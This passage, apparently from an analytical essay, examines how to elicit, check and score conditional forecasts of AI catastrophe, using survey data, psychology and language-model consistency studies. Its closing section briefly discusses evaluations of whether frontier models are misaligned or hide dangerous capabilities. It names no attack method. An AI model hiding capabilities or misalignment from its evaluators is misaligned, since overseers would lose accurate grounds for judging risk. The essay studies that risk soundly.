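No one can run the basic test on Samotsvety's answers either, because the group didn't give a probability for AGI by 2070. It gave AGI a 32% chance within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. If the chance by 2070 lies between those two, the minimum probability of existential catastrophe from AI is between 12% and 28%. The takeover forecast of 25% doesn't conflict with any part of that range, because it covers a narrower outcome and only runs to 2100.

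### When a group fails the test but nobody in it does

All these calculations for Good Judgment and Samotsvety combine group figures, and a group can fail the test even if every member passes. The three invented forecasters below all believe there is no risk without AGI by 2070.

| Forecaster | Chance of AGI by 2070 | Risk given AGI | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 2% |
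| C | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| Mean | 50% | 10.3% | 2.6% |

Each person's answers are consistent with one another, but the group medians are not. Multiplying the median probability of AGI (0.5) by the median probability of catastrophe given AGI (10%) implies a headline risk of at least 5%, yet the median headline forecast is only 2%. The means have the same problem, since 0.5 × 10.3% is 5.2% and the mean headline forecast is 2.6%. The mismatch arises because the person in this group who thinks AGI is most likely also gives the lowest risk of catastrophe if it arrives, and averaging each question separately loses that connection.

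One way to keep the group's averages consistent is to calculate each person's probability that AGI arrives and a catastrophe follows, then average those probabilities, which gives 2.6% here. Dividing that by the mean chance of AGI gives a group risk of 5.3% given AGI, which fits the mean headline forecast exactly. This method gives more weight to people who think AGI is likely.

Good Judgment's 2.4% and the 0.2% from the six steps are both products of medians, so neither is a true minimum for the group or for anyone in it. A fair test would be to check each person's answers separately and report how many people were inconsistent.

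### Why the sceptics' average almost quadrupled

The average headline forecast rose from 0.25% in the tree study in July 2023 to 0.94% in the scenario survey of early 2024. Of the original eight superforecasters, one went from 0.1% to 0.4%, another from 1% to 4.2%, five didn't change their forecasts, and one dropped out.

Those two changes add up to 3.5 percentage points, or 0.5 points when averaged over seven people. Even if the person who dropped out had a headline of zero, the new average would be no more than about 0.8%. The rest of the increase probably arose because the team averaged the chance of each scenario and the risk in each scenario separately, then multiplied the averages, which can inflate a result, as it did for forecasters A, B and C. Some people's scenario answers may also have implied a higher headline than the one they stated.

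One person's move from 1% to 4.2% accounts for about two-thirds of the rise. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events between the surveys, or thinking through the scenarios, may have changed people's minds. Five people lived through the same months and did the same exercise without changing their headline forecasts, which doesn't favour either explanation. To separate the two explanations, the team would have needed a second group that gave new headline forecasts in early 2024 without working through any scenarios.

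### Why people contradict themselves

Psychologists have a reason to take the second explanation seriously. In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, in which people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, s, meaning how strongly the evidence that comes to mind favours it. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

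s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Splitting an event into specific possibilities, which Tversky and Koehler called unpacking, tends to raise the total probability people give it. Someone might give "extinction caused by AI" a 1% chance and then, when asked about the possibilities separately, give 0.5% to an engineered disease, 0.4% to an AI-started nuclear war and 0.6% to all other AI causes. The total is now 1.5%, although only the description has changed. The higher figure may be more accurate if the person had forgotten some of the possibilities, or less accurate if vivid descriptions made each one seem likelier than it is.

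When a conditional question describes one route to catastrophe, people may judge that route more likely than they judged all routes combined when answering the general headline question. That would produce the kind of inconsistency the tree survey checked for. The superforecasters' other answers also fit this account. Between the one-minute round and the longer survey two months later, the average chance they gave the events rose from 24% to 30.5% for 2030 and from 19% to 28% for the later dates. However, news during those two months and the team's changes to a few questions may also have contributed to the increases.

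Whether a breakdown should raise an estimate depends on how its parts combine. Unpacking splits an event into alternatives, whose probabilities add up. Carlsmith's steps must all happen, so their probabilities multiply, and each extra step can only reduce the product. A survey designer could therefore raise the same person's forecast by listing scenarios or lower it by listing a chain of steps.

In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) offer a simpler account, in which people follow probability theory but make random errors. A person estimates a probability by recalling cases and counting how many fit, and has some chance d of miscounting each case. If the right answer is p, the average estimate is

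(1 − 2d) × p + d

If d is only 1%, a belief that should come out as 0.1% is 1.1% on average, while a belief of 50% stays at 50%. Such errors would be most serious for the tiny probabilities in forecasts of extinction.

The errors cancel in some combinations of answers. For example, the chance of A plus the chance of B should equal the chance of both plus the chance of at least one. Each sum contains two estimates with the same average error, so people's answers should follow this rule on average. *A model of conditional probability judgment* extends the idea to conditional estimates and reports an experiment that strongly confirmed its predictions about where people would follow or depart from the rules of probability.

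If random error is the main cause, the failure rate depends heavily on which condition a survey uses. Someone who thinks all the danger from AI comes through AGI by 2070 has a headline equal to the minimum, so a small error in the wrong direction makes them fail. Someone asked about an event that contributes a tenth of their total risk has much more room for error. A high failure rate on AGI questions therefore wouldn't prove that people reason worse about AGI.

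Asking only people with inconsistent answers to revise them can also bias the results. For example, ten people might hold identical beliefs that are only just consistent. Five overstate the conditional risk and are asked to revise, while the other five understate it and are not. If the first five then lower their answers, the average conditional risk ends up below what the group believes. A fairer survey would ask everyone to reconsider, or ask everyone twice and average their answers.

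The superforecasters' answers varied a lot between the one-minute and 20-minute rounds, so there was a lot of variation to average out. Their estimates of how likely the 2030 events were had a correlation of 0.37 between rounds, and their estimates of the extinction risk if those events happened had a correlation of 0.2. For the later questions, the correlations were 0.5 and 0.92, so conditional forecasts aren't always less stable than forecasts of the events themselves.

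### Language models and the same rules

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of related questions in separate conversations, so it never sees its earlier answers. This makes it much easier to measure how often answers are inconsistent than in a survey of busy experts. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten consistency rules to questions from forecasting sites and news articles.

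Researchers treated a model's probabilities as betting odds and calculated how much an opponent could win whatever happened. Answers failed if they were at least as exploitable as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, often failed.

| Rule | Failures on questions from forecasting sites | Failures on questions from news articles |
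|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| Chance of a condition × chance of the outcome given the condition = chance of both | 41% | 66% |
| Law of total probability | 47% | 45% |

More recent models do much better on simple rules. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on giving mutually exclusive outcomes suitable probabilities and on rating an outcome at least as likely as anything that implies it. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven current models on a more demanding rule, the law of total probability.

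Each model read some records, such as a news source's past reports, and judged whether a new claim was true. In separate conversations, it also judged whether the source was careful, and how likely the claim was if the source was careful and if it was careless. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points from the answers its other judgments implied, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had a gap about three times as large as Opus's on the study's main scale. Longer reasoning didn't help, since the two most consistent models reasoned far less than most of the others.

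Potash then asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from lasting contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but most of GLM's gaps appeared only in some wordings, while Gemini's more often persisted, so averaging several answers would help GLM more than Gemini. Nobody has made this distinction for people's forecasts of AI catastrophe. Doing so would show whether asking again is enough to resolve the inconsistencies or whether respondents hold conflicting beliefs.

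These results may not carry over to extinction forecasts from the same models. Potash used only questions with correct answers between 10% and 90%, while the contradictions in human surveys of AI risk often involve probabilities below 1%. The models also answered in separate conversations, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats consistency within one conversation as a weaker test. Survey respondents are in a similar position to a model answering within one conversation, because they can remember or look back at what they just wrote.

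### Does making the answers consistent make them more accurate?

Consistent forecasters tend to be accurate. Across the language models that Paleka and colleagues tested, violations of the rule for conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For violations of the law of total probability, the correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11. Part of the relationship arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. A forecaster can also satisfy the law of total probability perfectly by answering 50% to every question, though such forecasts would be useless.

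Paleka and colleagues also tried forcing GPT-4o mini's answers to be consistent. They asked it related questions and replaced its answers with the consistent set that an opponent would use to bet against it. The new answers broke the chosen rules less often, but they weren't reliably more accurate or more consistent with other rules.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several ways to repair the answers of GPT-5.1 with web search. They measured accuracy on 1,587 questions that had since resolved, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better.

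| Repair | Change in Brier score | Reduction in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent answers | −2.8% | 100% |
| Have a language model rewrite the answers, without special training | +4.0% | 100% |
| Average ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | 42–53% |
| Train a model to reconcile the answers using the reasoning behind them | −9.3% | 83–86% |

Perfect consistency came with a small gain in accuracy in one case and a clear loss in another, so consistency alone doesn't explain the improvements. When Yuan and colleagues hid the reasoning from their trained model, its improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. Averaging ten forecasts, which is not designed to remove contradictions, achieved most of the best method's gain, as we would expect if many of the contradictions were random error.

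An example from the same paper shows what a mechanical repair can and can't achieve. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, which is impossible. The nearest consistent answers are 45% and 45%. Suppose the right ones were 40% and 30%:

Total squared error before the repair: 0² + 0.20² = 0.040

Total squared error after the repair: 0.05² + 0.15² = 0.025

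Making the answers consistent has reduced the total error, but it has also made the correct answer less accurate. For simple rules like this one, moving to the nearest consistent answers never increases the total squared error, but it can make individual answers worse, so the headline answer may not improve.

Even the guarantee about the total doesn't apply to conditional answers. It depends on the average of two consistent sets of answers also being consistent, and forecasters A, B and C show that this fails when one answer is multiplied by another. Yuan and colleagues didn't test conditional questions, so their results are only indirect evidence about how to repair a forecast of catastrophe given AGI.

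A survey on AI catastrophe can't wait for outcomes to show which way of correcting inconsistent answers was best. It can ask for all four numbers, including the risk without the condition, and show people the headline risk their answers imply. People could then change whichever answer they trust least and explain why. Publishing both the first and the final answers would show whether people who contradicted themselves mostly changed their answer about the date of AGI, its danger, or the headline risk.

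## Can anyone forecast well, or be scored, on a condition that is unlikely?

A person's answers can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. When the condition is unlikely, large errors are easy to make and hard to discover. Part of the reason lies in the definition of a conditional probability:

P(catastrophe | condition) = P(catastrophe and condition) / P(condition)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that the United States and China will agree by 2030 to halt the largest training runs, and a 0.5% chance that they will agree and AI will cause a catastrophe anyway. The risk given an agreement is then 0.5 / 5 = 10%. But few people can tell a 5% chance from one of 3% or 7%, and the 0.5% could just as easily be 0.25% or 0.75%:

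Lowest: 0.25 / 7 = about 3.6%

Highest: 0.75 / 3 = 25%

The answer could therefore be too high or too low by a factor of two or three, even though neither original estimate was off by more than two percentage points. Errors of the same size hardly matter when the condition is likely. If an agreement has a 50% chance, give or take two points, and the combination has a 5% chance, give or take a quarter of a point, the risk given an agreement is between 9.1% and 10.9%.

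The extremes arise only when a forecaster overestimates one number and underestimates the other. A forecaster who overestimates both would get 0.75 / 7, or about 11%, which is close to the correct 10%. But random errors don't always cancel. In Costello and Watts's model, a 1% chance of miscounting each remembered case turns a true 5% into 5.9% on average, and a true 0.5% into 1.5%. Dividing the second by the first gives 25% instead of 10%.

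Most respondents imagine the agreement in place and estimate the risk directly. This avoids magnifying the error through division, but their other answers barely constrain the estimate. Someone with a 2% headline forecast who gives the agreement a 5% chance can put the risk under it anywhere from 0% to 40% without breaking the law of total probability. Raising that risk from 5% to 15% would add only half a percentage point to the headline forecast, so a threefold mistake could easily go unnoticed.

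### When the condition never happens

Metaculus explains how it scores conditional pairs in *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023). In one example, forecasters gave the chance that Google's parent company would fall below $1 trillion in value if Microsoft's search engine, Bing, reached 5% of the market by March 2024, and the chance if Bing didn't. If Bing missed the target, Metaculus would score only the second forecast, however much research had gone into the first.

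Conditional markets have the same weakness, because they refund trades if the condition isn't met. A trader who spent days studying an AI treaty would probably get their money back years later and earn nothing for the work.

This weakens the incentive to be accurate in direct proportion to how unlikely the condition is. The statistician David Aldous gives the basic formula for tournaments that score people by squared error, where lower is better. If the true probability is p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

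p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is the same for everybody, and the second is the penalty for being wrong. If the right answer is 10% and a careless forecaster says 20%, the expected penalty is:

If the condition is certain: 0.10² = 0.01

If the condition has a 5% chance: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

Forecasters still get the best expected score by reporting their true probabilities, but if the condition has a one-in-twenty chance of being met, the expected reward for working those probabilities out is a twentieth of the usual amount. Even on ordinary questions, a scoring rule can encourage honesty without encouraging the right amount of effort. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a dispute over Metaculus' scoring. Everyone agreed that it rewarded honest probabilities, but critics objected that it gave people the wrong incentives about how much work to do and whether to take part.

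Luck is an even bigger obstacle to finding out who is good at this. On a single question, the forecaster who said 20% will beat the one who said 10% whenever the event happens, even if 10% was right. Over n independent questions like this one, the better forecaster's expected lead and the typical random variation in that lead are:

Expected lead: 0.01 × n

Random variation: 0.06 × √n

The lead reaches twice the random variation only after 144 scored questions. If each condition has a 5% chance of occurring, the organisers would have to ask about 2,880 questions for 144 to be scored.

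Forecasts can also affect whether the condition happens, which gives forecasters a reason to be dishonest. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, distinguish being right about conditions that can still occur after a forecast from being right about conditions that the forecast itself has ruled out. Ordinary scoring tests only the first.

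For example, a government might decide to slow AI development only if a forecaster says this would cut the risk by at least ten percentage points. Suppose the forecaster believes the risk is 5% without a slowdown and 4% with one. If the forecaster reports this honestly, the government doesn't act and the expected score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If the forecaster instead claims that the risk without a slowdown is 30%, the government acts, nobody tests the 30%, and the expected score improves to 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. Boeken and colleagues prove that scoring rules can't guarantee correct forecasts in general when the forecasts influence events. For forecasts that guide a decision, one of their solutions is to reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker.

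No reward works if the outcome is extinction, because nobody will be left to give or receive it. A forecaster who cares only about the score can ignore the worlds where everyone dies, and 0% is the best answer in all the others, so the usual scoring rule rewards the wrong answer. If the outcome were instead the death of a tenth of humanity, the survivors could settle the question, though perhaps not for a long time. The public series of questions from McCaslin and colleagues runs until July 2100.

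### Few precedents and no feedback

Skilled forecasters usually start from similar cases in the past. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used software to analyse the reasons people wrote for their forecasts in tournaments sponsored by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. When a question asked whether North Korea would launch a longer-range missile within about three months, one person speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another noted that the last such launch had been two years earlier. The most accurate forecasters made past comparisons like the second person's more often, wrote more about the past, and did more to weigh competing points of view.

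Forecasters will find it hard to identify a historical comparison for a world in which AGI arrives by 2035 or two rivals halt AI training. Nuclear treaties offer some evidence about how often rivals comply, but AI training, unlike building warheads, gets cheaper every year and can be done in ordinary data centres. Earlier inventions replaced only some kinds of human work. The choice of comparison could easily make a forecast several times higher or lower, and no record shows which comparisons have produced accurate forecasts.

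People forecasting on a condition they think is unlikely also have to choose which of their beliefs to assume is wrong. A superforecaster who in 2022 gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070 might have thought that progress would need new ideas, that computing power would become too expensive, or that robots would lag behind. They might imagine a sudden breakthrough that nobody understands if they dropped the first belief, but a gradual spread of familiar machines if they dropped the third. Someone who already expected AGI could describe the future they had in mind.

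Practice doesn't help forecasters much without results to learn from. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but forecasting existential risk involves "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes", according to *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock 2022). Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, told 80,000 Hours that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's figures for extinction could be too high or too low.

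### Rewarding people for predicting one another

Reciprocal scoring is an attempt to reward careful work on questions whose answers nobody will know in time. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe the basic procedure:

1. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Everybody answers the same question, such as the risk of catastrophe if countries sign a treaty.
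3. The organisers calculate each team's median answer.
4. They pay each forecaster according to how close that person's answer is to the other team's median.

The organisers can pay as soon as the answers are in, so the reward is the same whether a condition has a 5% or a 50% chance. If forecasters expect the other team to look hard for the truth, they can best predict its answer by doing the same.

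Forecasters rewarded for agreeing with each other might also settle on a lazy answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers can be stable, because anyone who departs from the shared answer loses the prize. The lazy answers stop being stable if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the work and everybody believes that careful work leads to the same number.

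The second assumption is doubtful for AI catastrophe. Samotsvety's members had spent weeks discussing a long report on the subject, and their answers still ranged from 4% to 98%. A forecaster who expects that much disagreement has to guess the middle of the other team's answers, which depends partly on who is on the team.

A forecaster may also hold back a belief because the other team seems biased or lacks information. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams to reduce the risk of missing information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Large teams can find published articles this way, but not an AI company's secret test results. Friends on opposite teams could also cheat by agreeing on their answers, so the organisers would have to keep membership anonymous.

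In the main experiment, in June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. They offered one group prizes for accuracy, a second prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third prizes by lottery. The scores below are medians among the 1,284 people left after exclusions and the 17 superforecasters on the panel. Lower scores are better.

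| Group | Error in the central forecast | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as ordinary scoring for the central forecasts and slightly worse for the full range, and it clearly beat the lottery on both. This is good evidence that people respond to the incentive. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on what happened, so the people trying to match them were indirectly rewarded for accuracy. When both teams forecast extinction, neither can be scored on the outcome.

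A second study asked questions closer to those about AI policy. In August 2020, two teams of superforecasters and other proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid, first with no sudden change in policy and then under 13 measures or packages of measures. They were told to assume that each policy took effect immediately with all else equal, so that they wouldn't infer a worse epidemic from a stricter rule. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83.

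The teams agreed with each other, but their forecasts were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the true figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and there were almost 317,000 deaths by late September. The ranking of policies could still be right, and later research supported parts of it, such as the low placing for a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. The research gave less support to the forecast that a stay-at-home order would save more lives than any other single measure. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes changed their answers, by about 15% on average.

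### Do good predictors of other people know more about AI?

The 2022 tournament used a different version for its questions about dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and the prize depended on those predictions. This removed the reason for participants to adjust their own forecasts towards the crowd, but also meant the prize didn't depend directly on their own forecasts.

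Hadshar reports that people who predicted others well gave lower estimates of risk. The table compares median headline forecasts for 2100.

| Group | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | AI causes extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best-scoring fifth of superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All domain experts | 12% | 3% |
| Best-scoring fifth of domain experts (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

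If the score measures good judgment, the experts' median forecast for extinction is more than ten times too high, and the best-scoring experts are less worried than the average superforecaster. But the score may instead measure how well people know one another, in which case the table provides very little evidence about AI.

Some evidence supports the second view. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers. The superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small group that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

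Familiarity doesn't obviously explain the pattern among the superforecasters themselves, though. If people scored well because they assumed that others shared their views, the top scorers should have typical views, and their median should be close to the group's. Their median for extinction was less than a quarter of the group's. People with high scores have also been more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether that holds for events decades away. One group had only 16 people and the other five, so it would be unwise to discard the higher estimates on this evidence.

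### What the track record covers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts in the relevant field, and both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. The participants' median forecasts were much more accurate than a typical participant's own.

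AI was the main subject on which the experts did better than the superforecasters. Both groups forecast when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, a result that the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across this question and three tests of language models, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

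These results came from questions about things like test scores, hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and they didn't test any conditional forecast of catastrophe. They also don't help us choose between people who made one, because the Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

Older forecasts offer a little evidence about rare events over longer periods. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) checks forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did. This suggests that subject knowledge can sometimes help in forecasting slow, unusual developments, although these forecasts were not conditional.

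Conditional forecasts are easier to test in a simulated world, because researchers can make the condition happen. IARPA's FOCUS programme did this for forecasts of what would have happened if one past event had been different. Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the programme's first round, in which four groups of forecasters competed using several simulations, including a pandemic and the strategy game Civilization V. In one game, the Inca became the leading power by turn 500, and the forecasters had to estimate what would have happened if the river around the Inca capital had dried up at the start. The organisers could run the altered game repeatedly and compare the forecasts with the results.

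Thirty superforecasters answered 100 questions of this kind over a year, and Quartz describes them as successful. Before each forecast about Civilization, they could consult 50 simulated games with six players each, which gave them 300 cases to start from, an advantage that nobody has with AGI. IARPA reports that hundreds of people took part in FOCUS and that it improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary gives no accuracy figures.

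*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the programme, compares ways of combining team members' forecasts. Teams of three answered 18 questions each. Including each person's first forecast as well as the final one gave the largest improvement over a plain average, reducing the error score by 0.0066. Giving more weight to members who had been accurate about what happened in the simulation made the team's answers slightly worse, by 0.0019. The differences are tiny, but they don't support the idea that people who are good at ordinary forecasts will also be the best at conditional ones.

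A newer test uses Freeciv, a free game similar to Civilization. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) show forecasters a report on the game at turn 60. They then copy the saved game, change one fact in the copy and play it forward to find the correct answer. In the first trials, they either made one civilisation a republic or gave it 500 extra gold. All nine language models had a positive average gain on these questions, but none gained more than 0.062 on the study's scale. Lee and colleagues call the trials demonstrations, not a full test. The game's computer players also follow fixed rules, unlike governments.

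Few people have tried this benchmark. Ten participants answered 24 ordinary questions about two games, with no change imposed on either game, and their combined forecasts scored about as well as a forecast that gave every range of answers the same probability. Many of the same researchers also appear throughout this work. Karger, for example, helped develop reciprocal scoring, is an author of ForecastBench-Sim, and competed in FOCUS as a superforecaster.

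No published study seems to have scored forecasts on a large set of real-world conditional questions after their conditions were met. Metaculus could provide one, since it introduced conditional pairs in February 2023 and many of the conditions should have resolved by now. Comparing the scored forecasts by how likely each condition had looked would show whether people do worse on unlikely ones.

AI has already met the condition for the 1.5% forecast in the biological-risk study, but one outcome can't test that forecast well. It will look reasonable if there is no epidemic in 2028, and an epidemic wouldn't prove much about its accuracy. The tournament's next results, due in 2030, will include whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the forecasts that assumed AGI will apply to the real world, and researchers can at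 least check whether that world looks like the one the forecasters described.

### Making the forecasts easier to test

Organisers could replace the distant catastrophe with an outcome observable soon after the condition is met. For a treaty, this might be whether inspectors report a serious violation within two years. Forecasters could then expect a result in their lifetimes if the condition occurs. But the stand-in has to be connected to the catastrophe, and the sceptics and worried experts in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had little success finding such connections. Accuracy on short-range questions has not correlated with any particular view of long-term risk, so doing well on the stand-ins would give little extra reason to trust a forecaster about extinction.

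Choosing a more likely condition solves more of the problem. The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's first release on safety grounds by 2030. A question conditional on this would keep half the usual reward for accuracy instead of a twentieth, and small errors in the probabilities would matter much less. But it would also be less informative about a treaty, which is a much stronger measure. Organisers could ask the same people about both, and check whether their forecasts for the weaker measure prove accurate before relying on their forecasts for the stronger one.

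Another approach is to ask about many unlikely conditions and award one prize for the whole set. With 20 independent conditions that each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

Forecasters who are asked about twenty unlikely conditions don't know which will occur, so they have a reason to take all of them seriously. But they have to do twenty times the work, and they may never win a prize because none of the conditions may occur. Conditions about AI are also far from independent. The same frightening accident might lead to a licensing law, a treaty and a ban on large training runs, so several conditions might occur together or none at all. Asking about a dozen near-term outcomes under each condition would help, because any condition that occurred would then provide more than one result to score.

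Organisers could also offer larger rewards for less likely conditions. Boeken and colleagues discuss an earlier method of this type, called inverse probability weighting. Multiplying the reward by 20 would offset a 5% chance that the condition occurs, but only if the chance really is 5%. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 1% would still expect only a fifth of the normal reward. Most participants would receive nothing and a few would receive a great deal, largely by luck.

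None of these methods helps with forecasts of extinction by 2100, for which reciprocal scoring is probably still the best available incentive. Its results would be more convincing if the organisers mixed in questions that will resolve within a year or two and didn't tell participants which questions they would score against real events, because the teams would then have a reason to aim at the truth on every question. The organisers could also recruit people who don't know one another and check whether the best predictors still give lower estimates.

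Whatever the incentive, forecasters should report a range and state how likely they think the condition is. In the treaty example, "10%, but plausibly anywhere from 4% to 25%" would stop readers from treating another person's 15% as a disagreement. People may still make their ranges too narrow. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis of a language model's forecasts of how much gold civilisations would hold. In the forecasts that looked furthest ahead, about half the results fell below the model's 10th percentile, when only a tenth should have. Asking people the same question several times, in different words and some weeks apart, would show how much their answers vary without relying on the ranges they report.

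A wide range can still be enough for a decision. A government's advisers might put the risk at 4% to 25% with a treaty and 30% to 50% without one. If both ranges describe the effect of signing, the treaty looks better even at its highest estimated risk. If the second range were 10% to 30%, the two would overlap and the forecasts would not settle whether to sign.

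## Can these questions show whether alignment looks harder or easier than before?

Even imprecise forecasts can be informative if the same people answer the same questions again a year or two later. But a change in someone's overall probability of catastrophe can be misleading. The invented forecaster below now gives a lower probability of catastrophe for each possible AGI arrival date, but a higher probability overall.

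| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early AGI | 20% | 70% |
| Risk given early AGI | 20% | 15% |
| Risk otherwise | 5% | 4% |
| Headline | 8% | 11.7% |

The headline forecast rises by 3.7 percentage points because this forecaster now thinks early AGI, which they consider more dangerous, is much more likely. Let w be the chance of early AGI, a the risk if it comes early, and b the risk otherwise. The rise splits exactly into a part due to the change in w and a part due to the changes in a and b, if each part holds the other quantities at the midpoint between their values in the two surveys.

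Weights: change in w × (average a − average b)

Conditional risks: average w × change in a + (1 − average w) × change in b

For this forecaster:

Weights: 0.50 × (17.5 − 4.5) = +6.5 points

Conditional risks: 0.45 × (−5) + 0.55 × (−1) = −2.8 points

Demographers use the same calculation to compare death rates in countries whose populations differ in age. The midpoints are a convention. Using the first survey's risks and the second survey's weights would give +7.5 and −3.8, and the reverse would give +5.5 and −1.8. Both choices give the same signs here, but they may not if one conditional risk rises while the other falls. In that case, it is better to look at the two risks separately.

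An analyst should do this for each person and then average the results, because a group's medians may not satisfy the law of total probability. Doing this also requires conditional answers from both dates, which Christiano's public estimates don't include.

### Why a conditional risk can fall

The second part of the split is closer to alignment difficulty than the headline is, but it includes other beliefs too. Policy alone could account for all of the −2.8 points. In the first invented example of dates and policies, early AGI carried a risk of 8% with a slowdown and 24% without one, and later AGI carried a risk of 2% or 8%. Suppose the forecaster still believes all four figures but now thinks a slowdown is more likely:

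Early AGI, first survey: 25% × 8% + 75% × 24% = 20%

Early AGI, second survey: 56% × 8% + 44% × 24% = 15%

Otherwise, first survey: 50% × 2% + 50% × 8% = 5%

Otherwise, second survey: 67% × 2% + 33% × 8% = 4%

These are the same conditional risks as in the table. The forecaster has become more confident in governments but has learned nothing about alignment. Asking about all four combinations of date and policy would show this, because none of the four risks would have changed.

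Forecasts also depend on expected effort. If AI companies double their spending on safety, a forecaster may lower their estimate of the risk even though the problem is as hard as ever. How much the effort helps depends on how hard the problem is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, argues that if the problems are difficult but within reach of Anthropic's approach, it may be enough for the company to care about safety and run its operations well. If they are far harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone. Two forecasters who disagree about the difficulty could therefore see the same improvement in a company's practices and reasonably change their forecasts by very different amounts.

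Risk can also fall because developers give AI systems less freedom to act, or because better safeguards stop terrorists from using them. These changes could lower the overall risk even if alignment looked harder than before. Good Judgment's superforecasters, for example, were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment but less worried about catastrophe.

A low risk estimate may not show why the risk is low. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged that its existing models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that judgment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report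 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its conclusion on several separate claims: that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent many of the possible harms. The invented figures below show why it matters which of them a low estimate relies on.

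| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Model is capable of causing a catastrophe | 2% | 50% |
| Model is dangerously misaligned, if capable | 25% | 1% |
| Safeguards fail, if both are true | 40% | 40% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Risk if the model is certainly capable | 10% | 0.4% |

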